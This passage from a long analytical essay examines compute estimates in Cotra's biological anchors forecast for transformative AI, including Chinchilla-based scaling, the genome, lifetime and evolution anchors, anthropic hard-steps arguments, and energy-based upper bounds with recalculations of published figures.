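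nostalgebraist pointed out something odd about this. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to get better models from the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer, yet their finding raised Cotra's estimate. This happens because her formula bases the model's size on the brain and ignores how capable smaller models become. The effect on her overall forecast was limited, since she had already given substantial weight to values of α of 1 or more.

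The new rule also allows a rough check on the short-horizon anchor. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 tokens:

6 × 3e14 × 6e15 = about 1e31 FLOP

This matches Cotra's short-horizon median, but partly by coincidence. A token takes a fraction of a second to read, while her middle value for a short horizon is 32 seconds. If every data point took 32 seconds and the model still needed 20 data points per parameter, her formula would give about 2e33 FLOP.

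Later work has mostly supported the ratio for ordinary text. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites other teams who found that data and parameters should grow roughly together, though one found that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *InfoLaw* (2026) uses a formula in which data grows as about the 0.84 power of model size, close to Cotra's 0.8.

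The best ratio of data to parameters differs for other kinds of model and data. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose units send spikes, somewhat as neurons do. Its largest compute-optimal model had 2.44 billion parameters and trained on 7.1 billion tokens, about 3 per parameter. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) finds that the best ratio for models of molecules falls as compute grows. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that the choice of pretraining data can strongly shift the balance towards more data. A ratio measured on web text may therefore be wrong for whatever experience a transformative model would need.

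The extrapolation is also very long, since Cotra's 3e14 parameters are nearly 20,000 times the number in the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their rule. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines 24 published studies of this kind, one of which recommends less than one token per parameter, although its own training runs used about 8 to 488. Even so, moving α from 0.8 to 1 changes the estimate by about one order of magnitude, far less than the uncertainty about horizon length.

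### The genome as a parameter count

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes of information, and Cotra used this number as the parameter count. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes that guide the growth of large brains, not directly over the strengths of 1e14 or more synapses, and human designers might be able to do something similar.

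With F still at 1e16 FLOP/s and horizons between 1 and 32 years, her median is about 3e33 FLOP. This model has about 400,000 times fewer parameters than the one in the neural network anchors. With α at 0.8, it needs about 30,000 times fewer data points, which accounts almost exactly for the gap between this median and the long-horizon figure of 1e38 FLOP.

Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could soon build such a model. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of FLOP per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. If this easily gave good results, developers would probably have done it already to save compute. Designing the model might also require understanding how a genome produces a brain, and gradient descent might not work well on such a compact description.

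She found it more plausible to use the genome to estimate the mixture of horizons, so that developers would train an ordinary large network and about 7.5e8 of its data points might need long horizons. But her video game example counted against this too. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so with one data point per genome byte, a model that learns new games quickly should have cost less than $3 million to train. People had tried to build such models, and by 2020 none could learn a complex new game within minutes of play.

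### The case for staying near the lifetime figure

A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to run and 6 to train, so training it takes as much compute as running the finished model on three times its training data. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 years at ten tokens a second. At the same speed, a model with 3e14 parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter would have to run for about 57 million years to match its training compute. The ratio of training to running compute grows with model size because larger models train on more data. Developers often raise the ratio further by training small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to keep running compute low, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

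A brain has far less experience to learn from relative to its size. With 1e14 synapses and 1e9 seconds of childhood, it gets one second of experience for every 100,000 synapses. A second of sight and sound contains much more information than a token, but the contrast is still striking. Byrnes mentions Carl Shulman's proposed explanation that a brain of this size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans could not live that long. A machine could, so on this view AI's high ratio of data to network size reflects what a large network can usefully learn.

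Byrnes doubts this is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain stores much less information than its synapse count suggests, and he notes that people's skills often level off within a lifetime. He also sees no strong reason why a rule measured on language models should apply to the cortex, which learns differently. If a brain-like algorithm keeps the ratio at 20, training would take surprisingly little compute. If one gaming computer can run an AGI at human speed, as Byrnes thinks likely, 240 of them could train one in a month, provided the work divides neatly among them.

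Jacob Cannell, whose views on the brain's energy efficiency came up earlier, has made a broader comparison. He estimates how much computation each of several animals and artificial networks performs while it learns, and argues that this total largely predicts how capable it becomes. These are some of his figures:

| Learner | Total computation while learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5e17 |
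| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Chinchilla | 6e23 |
| Human | 1e25 |

His human figure is ten times the lifetime anchor because he estimates that the brain performs about 1e16 operations per second. He argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with a longer childhood, and that evolution had too little time to give it a fundamentally new design. If he is right, an artificial network with a good design should need roughly as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up.

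The animals in the table are in a plausible order, and so are the networks, but both orders would stay the same even if networks needed a thousand times as much computation as brains to reach the same ability. Only direct comparisons between animals and machines can rule that out, and those are the hardest to make. For example, AlexNet only classifies pictures, while a bee also flies, navigates and finds food. Cannell himself concedes that AGI may need new algorithms as well as more compute.

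### What an infant inherits

Each animal's count in the table also starts with a brain that natural selection had already shaped. Cotra suggests that a human baby may inherit advantages such as expectations about how objects behave and a readiness to learn language. Evolution may also have improved the learning process, so that a child learns more from each experience than an artificial network does. A machine without these advantages could need far more than 1e24 FLOP even if it matched the brain's speed exactly.

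Byrnes accepts that evolution built some complexity into the brain, such as its overall architecture and the settings that control learning, but he thinks a small team of programmers could find good enough versions by trial and error. The genome's size gives him some support. At 7.5e8 bytes, it holds about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even on the low synapse count, so it cannot specify most connections one by one. A baby must therefore inherit fairly compact instructions for growing and training a brain.

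Compact instructions can still be very hard to find. Natural selection acted on living animals for hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime anchor includes none of that search. Compute figures for artificial networks also leave out the experiments researchers ran to find designs that worked. The missing search may add little to the compute needed for AGI if programmers can copy or rediscover what evolution found, but if they have to repeat much of the search, 1e24 FLOP could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

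## Counting the computation done by evolution

Natural selection searched through living animals, so one way to measure the search is to estimate how much computation all their nervous systems performed. Cotra's evolution anchor does this for every animal from the first neurons to modern humans. The reasoning goes back at least to the 1970s, when Moravec argued that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution had done so, just as birds and insects showed that flight was possible before people could fly.

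*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success shows intelligence is not extremely hard to find, so people will probably find it by some method of their own. The second is that people could run evolution on computers by generating many variants of a program, testing them and making new variants from the best. Only the second needs an estimate of compute.

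Testing usually takes most of the compute in such a search. A test might involve simulating a brain as it grows, learns and acts, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. They start with 1e19 insects and assume each has 1e5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which gives 1e24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, bringing the total to 1e25. Humans add very little to this, since before agriculture they had fewer than 1e18 neurons between them.

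Shulman and Bostrom then estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. That is 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP in total. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their crudest models need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 1e34 FLOP/s and a total of 3e41 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, which is 18 to 28 orders of magnitude too slow if the low end is corrected. Computers were then improving by one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about 15 in a century.

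### Cotra's count of worms

Cotra multiplies three numbers:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

The first number is the time since animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around then. The other two numbers describe nematodes, tiny roundworms that include *C. elegans*. Their population is between 1e20 and 1e22. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so 1e4 FLOP/s per worm allows slightly more than one FLOP per second for each synapse.

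Worms dominate the count because they are, and probably always have been, so numerous. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, together perform nearly as much, 7e24 FLOP/s, but people did not exist for almost all of the period. Cotra therefore treats a nematode as the average ancestor.

In his 2026 review at Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agrees that all other animals add negligible computation, but Shulman and Bostrom's figures suggest that insects may add a substantial amount. Cotra's figure for a worm, which has 302 neurons, works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 1e24 insect neurons would perform 3e25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the worms. At the rate she uses for human brains, about 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, they would perform 1e28 FLOP/s, and the total for evolution would be 1e44 FLOP. Both results are probably too high, because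 many small insects have only a few thousand neurons and human neurons have unusually many synapses.

The figure for each worm is uncertain too. Carlsmith's ranges for spike rate and FLOP per spike give 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse, or 750 to 750,000 FLOP/s per worm. Combined with the range of population estimates, this gives totals from about 1e39 to 1e44 FLOP. Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other and expects that more research could easily improve it. Alexander's review gives the anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but Cotra's median is 1e41. The higher figure matches one that Ege Erdil, who has worked at Epoch AI, derived from the energy Earth receives.

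*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* counts lifetimes instead of seconds. It gives every individual a human brain, which performs about 1e24 FLOP while growing up, and considers three stretches of evolution:

| Period | Generations × population | Lifetimes | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 × 10,000 | 1e7 | 1e31 to 1e35 |
| All of *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 × 1 million | 1e11 | 1e35 to 1e39 |
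| Mammals | 1 million × 1 billion | 1e15 | 1e39 to 1e43 |

Multiplying the lifetimes by 1e24 gives the bottom of each range, and the rest of the range allows for uncertainty about the brain and about how efficiently AI developers could imitate it. The starting point changes the result by eight orders of magnitude. If programmers could begin with the equivalent of an early human brain, they would have to repeat far less of the search than if they began with the equivalent of a worm's brain.

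### The world the animals lived in

An animal's neurons respond to what it sees, touches and eats, so a computer that re-ran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra's estimate covers only the neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated totals for two of his examples. Minecraft, a video game set in a large world made of blocks, needs a computer capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, so running it for 1e16 seconds would take 5e27 FLOP. A supercomputer that simulated Earth's atmosphere had a top speed of 4.1e13 FLOP/s, which comes to 4e29 FLOP over the same period. This overestimates the computation needed for the atmosphere, because the machine ran faster than real time, simulating a day in about 25 minutes. Adding 4e29 FLOP would make no practical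 difference to Cotra's estimate of 1e41, which is more than a hundred billion times larger.

But one game of Minecraft could not hold 1e21 worms. Cotra estimates that animals' brains perform 1e25 FLOP/s in total. Using the same amount of compute to simulate their surroundings would only double the estimate, and would provide 2e10 FLOP/s for every square metre of Earth's surface. Each 10 m by 10 m square would then have four times the computing power that Minecraft needs. If every worm needed its own game of Minecraft, the environment would take 5e48 FLOP in total, and the brains' share would be negligible. So the objection matters only if very small animals need very detailed surroundings.

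Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving AI programs would need a detailed simulation of nature. AI programs already learn in abstract settings such as simple games and mathematical problems. An environment designed to reward reasoning might also work better than a copy of nature, which often rewards fast reflexes or sharp eyesight instead. Putting the programs in robots would avoid the need to simulate a world, but robots could learn only in real time, so important developments might take millions of years.

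At the other extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every molecule, on the grounds that DNA is what evolution actually changes:

1e10 people × 1e28 atoms each × 1e6 for other life and the environment × 1e16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 1e60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt found no explanation for the factor of 1e6. They also think that one FLOP per atom per second is far too low, because a simulation has to calculate how atoms affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules in one brain, 1e43 FLOP/s, is 1e15 times this calculation's figure for a whole body. Other steps make the result too high, because there were fewer than 1e7 people for most of human history and many of the atoms in their bodies had nothing to do with intelligence. The calculation gives a good idea of how impractical a molecular simulation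 would be, but it gives no reason to think one is needed.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed simulated world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They could not settle how fine the detail had to be, how much of Earth to include or which periods to skip. A smaller world would hold fewer organisms and so produce fewer mutations. The more they simplified, the less their figure reflected the computation evolution actually took. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP covers past computation in brains, and re-running evolution could take much more or much less compute.

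### The space of possible brains

A search can find a working design only if the set it searches contains one. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argues that evolution explored a much larger and more complicated set of designs than the algorithms of 2020 could represent. In a brain, signals loop back as well as move forwards, the wiring changes during life, and the rules governing each cell's activity seem more complex than those in an artificial network. Ahuja and Schmidt report that she doubts researchers even know how to specify such a set.

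Lin suggests estimating the size of the set of possible designs and then the compute needed to search it. The upper limit would be the compute needed to check every design, which would be too high to be useful. A genome of 7.5e8 bytes contains 6 billion bits, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. By comparison, Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have ever lived.

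Evolution therefore sampled almost none of the possible designs, and must have relied on improving existing ones. The compute a search needs depends less on the number of possible designs than on whether a series of small improvements leads from a poor design to a good one. If no such series exists among the designs available to programmers, even 1e41 FLOP might not be enough. Neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt quantify this risk.

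### Why a deliberate search should need less

Much of evolution's work had nothing to do with intelligence. Natural selection also shaped immune systems and the molecules that supply cells with energy, and programmers can ignore both. Intelligence can also be a disadvantage, because a better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change would improve. Shulman and Bostrom expect programmers to avoid many of these problems fairly easily. They say this could reduce the computation needed by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and see no good way to narrow the range.

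Those savings would reduce Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. The last figure is a thousandth of the compute used to train the image classifier ResNet-152, so a reduction that large from Cotra's estimate is not believable. It is more plausible from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, where much of the compute goes into very detailed neuron models.

Cotra gives two more reasons to expect that a search run by programmers would need less computation than evolution did. Habitats limit how many animals are alive at any time, but that number is probably still far larger than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test, since an animal with a better brain may still die by accident, whereas programmers can test directly for the abilities they want.

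Existing AI systems provide some evidence that artificial training is more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP, which by Cotra's count is less than one second of evolution. If the two processes were equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point about OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI put at 2.1e25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. These comparisons show that training can produce useful abilities with much less compute than evolution used, but they don't show that it can produce every human ability with similarly little compute.

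Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research would give the evolution anchor a 3% weight in Cotra's forecast instead of her 10%, because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. They use only each variant's overall score, so they get much less information from each trial than gradient descent does.

Cotra agreed that people could improve on evolution, but she left her median at 1e41 FLOP as a rough allowance for things she might have missed. For example, chemical signalling before the first neurons may have mattered, and simulating the DNA of a very small animal might take more compute than simulating its nervous system. She gave a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She could see how someone might defend 75%, but not how anyone would defend 50% or less.

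The evolution anchor has a weight of only 10% and serves mainly as an upper limit. A commenter on Erdil's forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* objected that nobody who relied on this count could have predicted the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that an upper limit does not have to predict that success. But the count is a sound upper limit only if a process like evolution would probably succeed with that much computation, and its single success on Earth may not show that it would.

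### Whether Earth was lucky

If evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can find themselves only where observers evolved. If intelligence is that rare, a computer that re-ran evolution once from the first neurons might well fail to produce it, even with a perfect simulation of Earth.

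Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain two approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman who knows this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence that many people exist. That evidence favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

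Under the self-indication assumption, it is almost impossible to believe that intelligence evolves extremely rarely, because a universe where it evolves easily contains far more observers. Even strong biological evidence that it evolves rarely would hardly change this conclusion. The assumption also implies that anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. People who find this unacceptable can use the self-sampling assumption alone, but then they can't use the fact that humans evolved to infer how hard it was. They need evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect.

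Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened among our own ancestors, but not that similar abilities appeared anywhere else. Octopuses have good memories, communicate visually and use tools, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food without being trained to. Complex learning and tool use therefore evolved several times from very simple beginnings, so they probably did not depend on extraordinary luck after that point.

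This evidence doesn't cover every step in the evolution of human intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the neuron itself may have evolved by luck, or the ancestor may have had some less obvious feature that made later brains possible. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that cannot be scaled up to human intelligence, much as a chess program cannot be extended to other kinds of thinking. No other species has reached the human level, but humans have driven many species to extinction, so the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

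### Hard steps

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the time the planet can support life, which is now thought to be about 5.5 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves earlier in Earth's history. Carter also saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should happen to be close to the planet's habitable lifetime. He concluded that the typical time is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

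Later work divides this history into steps. A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares the process to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks each take about the same fraction of an hour on average. The same would be true of a lock that normally took a million years. We can therefore infer very little from the timing of a successful history about how hard its hard steps were.

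It does reveal something about their number. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is roughly proportional to T^n. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is:

(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^n

This gives 21% for seven steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from Hanson, and about two in ten billion for a hundred steps. Under this model, Earth's history could include a few extremely improbable steps, but not hundreds.

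Erdil used the same rule to correct the evolution anchor. He took from Hanson's work a rough estimate that advanced civilisations arise on about one in 1e20 planets over ten billion years. The simplest correction would multiply Cotra's figure by 1e20, as if a programmer had to simulate that many planets. But the AI researcher John Schulman had pointed out that running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. With n hard steps, a search that runs ten times as long is 10^n times as likely to succeed. To overcome odds of one in 1e20, it has to run about 10^(20/n) times as long:

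| Number of hard steps | Multiply the compute by | Corrected evolution anchor, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e20 | 1e61 |
| 2 | 1e10 | 1e51 |
| 4 | 1e5 | 1e46 |
| 10 | 100 | 1e43 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report a correction of zero to six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 1e41 and 1e47 FLOP. The upper figure roughly fits three hard steps, the lowest number Hanson considers plausible. With only one or two, the correction would be far larger. The correction also depends on an estimate of how common civilisations are, although nobody has observed one besides our own. It covers every hard step, including any that came before the first neurons, such as the origin of life, and programmers would not have to repeat those.

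The case for no correction depends on when general intelligence appeared. In Hanson's model, hard steps are spread fairly evenly through a successful history, hundreds of millions of years apart. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, so Erdil suggests it was too quick to be a hard step. If most of what matters for general intelligence appeared during that change, luck in earlier steps would be irrelevant to AI. Erdil is unsure about this.

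Shulman and Bostrom draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. One is still possible because the wait for it could have begun long before the two lines separated. The model also cannot be used to detect quick dead ends. For example, the first nervous systems on most planets might evolve easily but be unable to develop into human-level brains, and leave no room for a better kind to evolve. Intelligence would then be rare, but the timing of evolution on the few successful planets would not be unusual.

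*We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball 2025) describes recent research suggesting that the hard steps may not have been as improbable as Carter's argument implies, and that environmental conditions played a large part in their timing. Oxygen may be an example, since animals that breathe it could not evolve until microbes had spent hundreds of millions of years adding it to the air. If delays like this explain why humans appeared so late, their lateness is no longer evidence of luck, and the evolution anchor may need little correction. But this would also weaken Erdil's reason for thinking that the last few million years were easy, which relies on the hard-steps model. Earth's conditions may themselves be unusual, but Shulman and Bostrom think that luck of this kind, such as favourable geology, is unlikely to matter much to people designing AI.

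## Bounding evolution by the energy Earth receives

Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP for evolution depends on how many worms have lived, how much their neurons compute and whether anything besides neurons matters. A limit based on energy doesn't depend on any of these. Almost all life runs on sunlight, directly or through food, and Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Dividing the total solar energy Earth has absorbed by that minimum gives an upper limit on how many bits could have been erased using sunlight, in brains or anywhere else.

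Ege Erdil made an estimate of this kind and arrived at 1e45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt describe and extend Erdil's estimate in their review of the evolution anchor. They arrived at upper limits slightly below Cotra's figure, but their results do not follow from the inputs they describe.

### Erdil's calculation

Erdil starts with an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year, which matches the sunlight Earth absorbs. Kaneko's *Does the biosphere lift nutrients against gravity, or redirect solar energy?* (2026) puts that sunlight at 3.8e24 joules a year, a steady power of about 1.2e17 watts. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the budget as what remains of the incoming sunlight after Earth has sent some energy back into space, but almost nothing remains, because Earth radiates nearly as much as it absorbs.

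Erdil first applies the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space:

4e24 joules per year ÷ 3e-23 joules per bit = about 1e47 bit erasures per year

He then makes four reductions:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
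| Evolution did not use most of Earth's energy | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

Together these reductions come to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 11 orders of magnitude, which gives 1e36 FLOP per year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. His ranges allow anything from 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP.

### Which temperature to use

The temperature in Landauer's formula is that of the surroundings that absorb the heat. For a living thing, these are the surrounding air, water or soil, and Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin. Earth eventually radiates the heat to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Using 255, 288 or 300 kelvin changes the result by less than 20%, but using 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, makes it about a hundred times too high.

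Cooling the planet would not increase the number of bits it could erase. Each joule could erase more bits at a lower temperature, but Earth would radiate far less heat, because the power an object radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. At 3 kelvin, Earth would give off only about a fifty-millionth of the heat it gives off now.

At 300 kelvin, with no other reduction, the limit over a billion years is:

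4e33 joules ÷ 3e-21 joules per bit = about 1e54 bit erasures

The energy bound is the part of the estimate that rests on physics, but it limits only bit erasures, and a reversible computer could in theory do more computing within the same limit. The bound is also 13 orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure, too high to help a forecaster.

The remaining three reductions, which lower the estimate from 1e54 to 1e45, are all matters of judgement. They total nine orders of magnitude, but Erdil's ranges for them add up to between 8 and 11. A cautious upper limit would use the smallest reductions, which give 1e46. Erdil's figure of 1e45 is therefore a rough guess at how much computing life has done, not a physical limit.

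### How much energy life gets

The reduction for unused energy is the easiest to check. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,760 kelvin, and *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (Kleidon, 2011) estimates that about 95% of its energy could in principle do useful work. In practice, most of that energy turns into heat as soon as it is absorbed. By Kaneko's figures, about a third of the energy Earth absorbs goes into evaporating water.

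Photosynthesis captures some of the energy before it becomes heat. Kleidon estimates that photosynthesis produces more than 2e14 watts of chemical energy, while non-living processes produce less than 1e12 watts. Plants and algae use part of the energy from photosynthesis themselves. The BioNumbers database entry *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units* gives the remainder as 0.21 watts per square metre, or about 1.1e14 watts for the whole Earth.

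So life gets roughly a thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which supports the upper end of Erdil's reduction of two to three orders of magnitude. If only nervous systems count, the reduction should be larger, because animals eat only some of what plants produce and use only some of that energy to run their neurons.

### How efficiently cells process information

The reduction for inefficiency is harder to settle, because efficiency varies enormously between biological processes. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life*, calculated how close some of these processes come to the Landauer limit. Their figure for protein-building is 26 times the limit, which Carlsmith gives as about ten times.

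A cell builds a protein by adding amino acids to a chain in a set order, choosing each from 20 kinds. Picking one kind out of 20 at random from a well-mixed pool would leave the order uncertain, and removing that uncertainty takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.2e-20 joules per amino acid. The cell spends the energy of four ATP molecules, about 3.2e-19 joules. Kempes and colleagues did the same calculation for copying DNA, which has four kinds of letter, and compared both results with published figures for synapses and supercomputers:

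| Process | Energy used, as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 26 |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 165 |
| Signalling at a synapse | 1e5 to 1e8 |
| One bit operation in the best supercomputers of the time | about 1e8 |

The multiple for proteins depends on which steps are counted. Two of the four ATP molecules only prepare the amino acid, and leaving them out halves the figure. Including the step that copies the gene's instructions into RNA roughly doubles it. Kempes and colleagues say that neither choice is right or wrong, because each suits a different question.

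Erdil's allowance of four to five orders of magnitude is much too large for copying molecules and, if anything, too small for synapses. It can be right only as a compromise between the two, and the estimate gives no basis for weighting them.

The choice matters a great deal because cells copy so much. Kempes and colleagues calculate that life would add about 1.9e30 amino acids to proteins every second if all cells grew as slowly as the slowest bacteria. Over a billion years, that comes to 6e46 additions, 60 times Erdil's total for everything evolution computed. Each addition selects one of 20 amino acids, which amounts to about 4.3 bits, so at Erdil's rate of 100 to 1,000 bits per FLOP, the additions equal between 2.5e44 and 2.5e45 FLOP. Building proteins could alone account for his whole estimate. Much of that work is routine repair in microbes, which someone trying to produce intelligence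 would not want to repeat.

Earth's energy supply can rule out some very high estimates. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, calculated that if cells were transcribing all the world's DNA into RNA at once, they would process about 1e39 letters per second. The researchers expected the true rate to be much lower but could not estimate it. At the Landauer limit for choosing among four letters, processing 1e39 letters per second would take about 6e18 watts, roughly 50 times the sunlight Earth absorbs. Cells therefore cannot be transcribing more than about 2% of the DNA at any moment, and the true share must be far smaller because real cells are less efficient than the limit and get only a fraction of the sunlight.

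### Converting sunlight at a brain's efficiency

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a more informative limit than Landauer's. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight supports less computing than a joule used by a human brain, because most sunlight only warms air, land and water. Calculating how much computing human brains could do with all that energy should therefore give an upper limit on evolution's compute.

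In a second version, they divided the brain's FLOP/s by the power of the whole body. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the brain uses about 20% of the calories a person burns, so this version gives results about five times lower. These are their figures for evolution, in FLOP:

| Efficiency assumed | Lower estimate | Best guess | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1.7e36 | 8.7e37 | 6.1e40 |
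| Human body | 1.8e35 | 1.8e37 | 1.7e40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that the evolution anchor's upper limit could come down from 1e41 to 2e40 FLOP. But a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP, and over a billion years Earth absorbs 4e33 joules:

4e33 joules ÷ 2e-14 joules per FLOP = 2e47 FLOP

This is about three million times their upper limit for the brain and two billion times their best guess. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed cannot explain the difference, since even 1e13 FLOP/s would give 2e45. The published summary does not explain it either. The formulas at the start of their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, simply divide the energy available by the energy per FLOP.

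The most likely explanation is that Ahuja and Schmidt converted one year's energy instead of a billion years' worth, which would make their estimates a billion times too low. At 2e-14 joules per FLOP, their best guess of 8.7e37 corresponds to 1.7e24 joules, which is less than one year's sunlight. Their upper limit of 6e46, based on Landauer's principle, corresponds to the same energy at about 3 kelvin. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and they published the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. If it is correct, their best guesses should be about 9e46 for the brain and 2e46 for the body, and the energy argument would be no reason to lower Cotra's figure.

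The corrected brain calculation roughly agrees with Erdil's. His allowances for erasures per FLOP and for inefficiency together imply between 3e-15 and 3e-13 joules per FLOP, a range that includes the brain's 2e-14. If life gets a thousandth of the sunlight, the brain calculation's total falls from 2e47 to 2e44 FLOP, not far below his 1e45. His energy per FLOP therefore looks reasonable for brains, but most living things don't have one.

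Even the corrected figure may not be a safe upper limit for life as a whole. Kempes and colleagues calculate that slow-growing cells would add about 3.7e13 amino acids to proteins per joule of usable sunlight. A brain performs about 5e13 FLOP per joule. If adding an amino acid counted as one operation, protein-building alone would nearly match the brain's efficiency, even when its energy use includes all the sunlight that life never uses.

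### Whether the biosphere could power the worms

Energy can also test Cotra's count of animals directly, though Ahuja and Schmidt do not use it that way. She estimates that the world's nematodes together perform 1e25 FLOP/s. If their neurons were as efficient as a human brain, they would need:

1e25 FLOP/s × 2e-14 joules per FLOP = 2e11 watts

That is about 0.2% of the 1.1e14 watts that photosynthesis leaves for other organisms. Even if worms' neurons were a hundred times less efficient than ours, they would use less than a fifth of that power. The biosphere could therefore have supported the computing that Cotra describes, although this does not show that the worms did that much.

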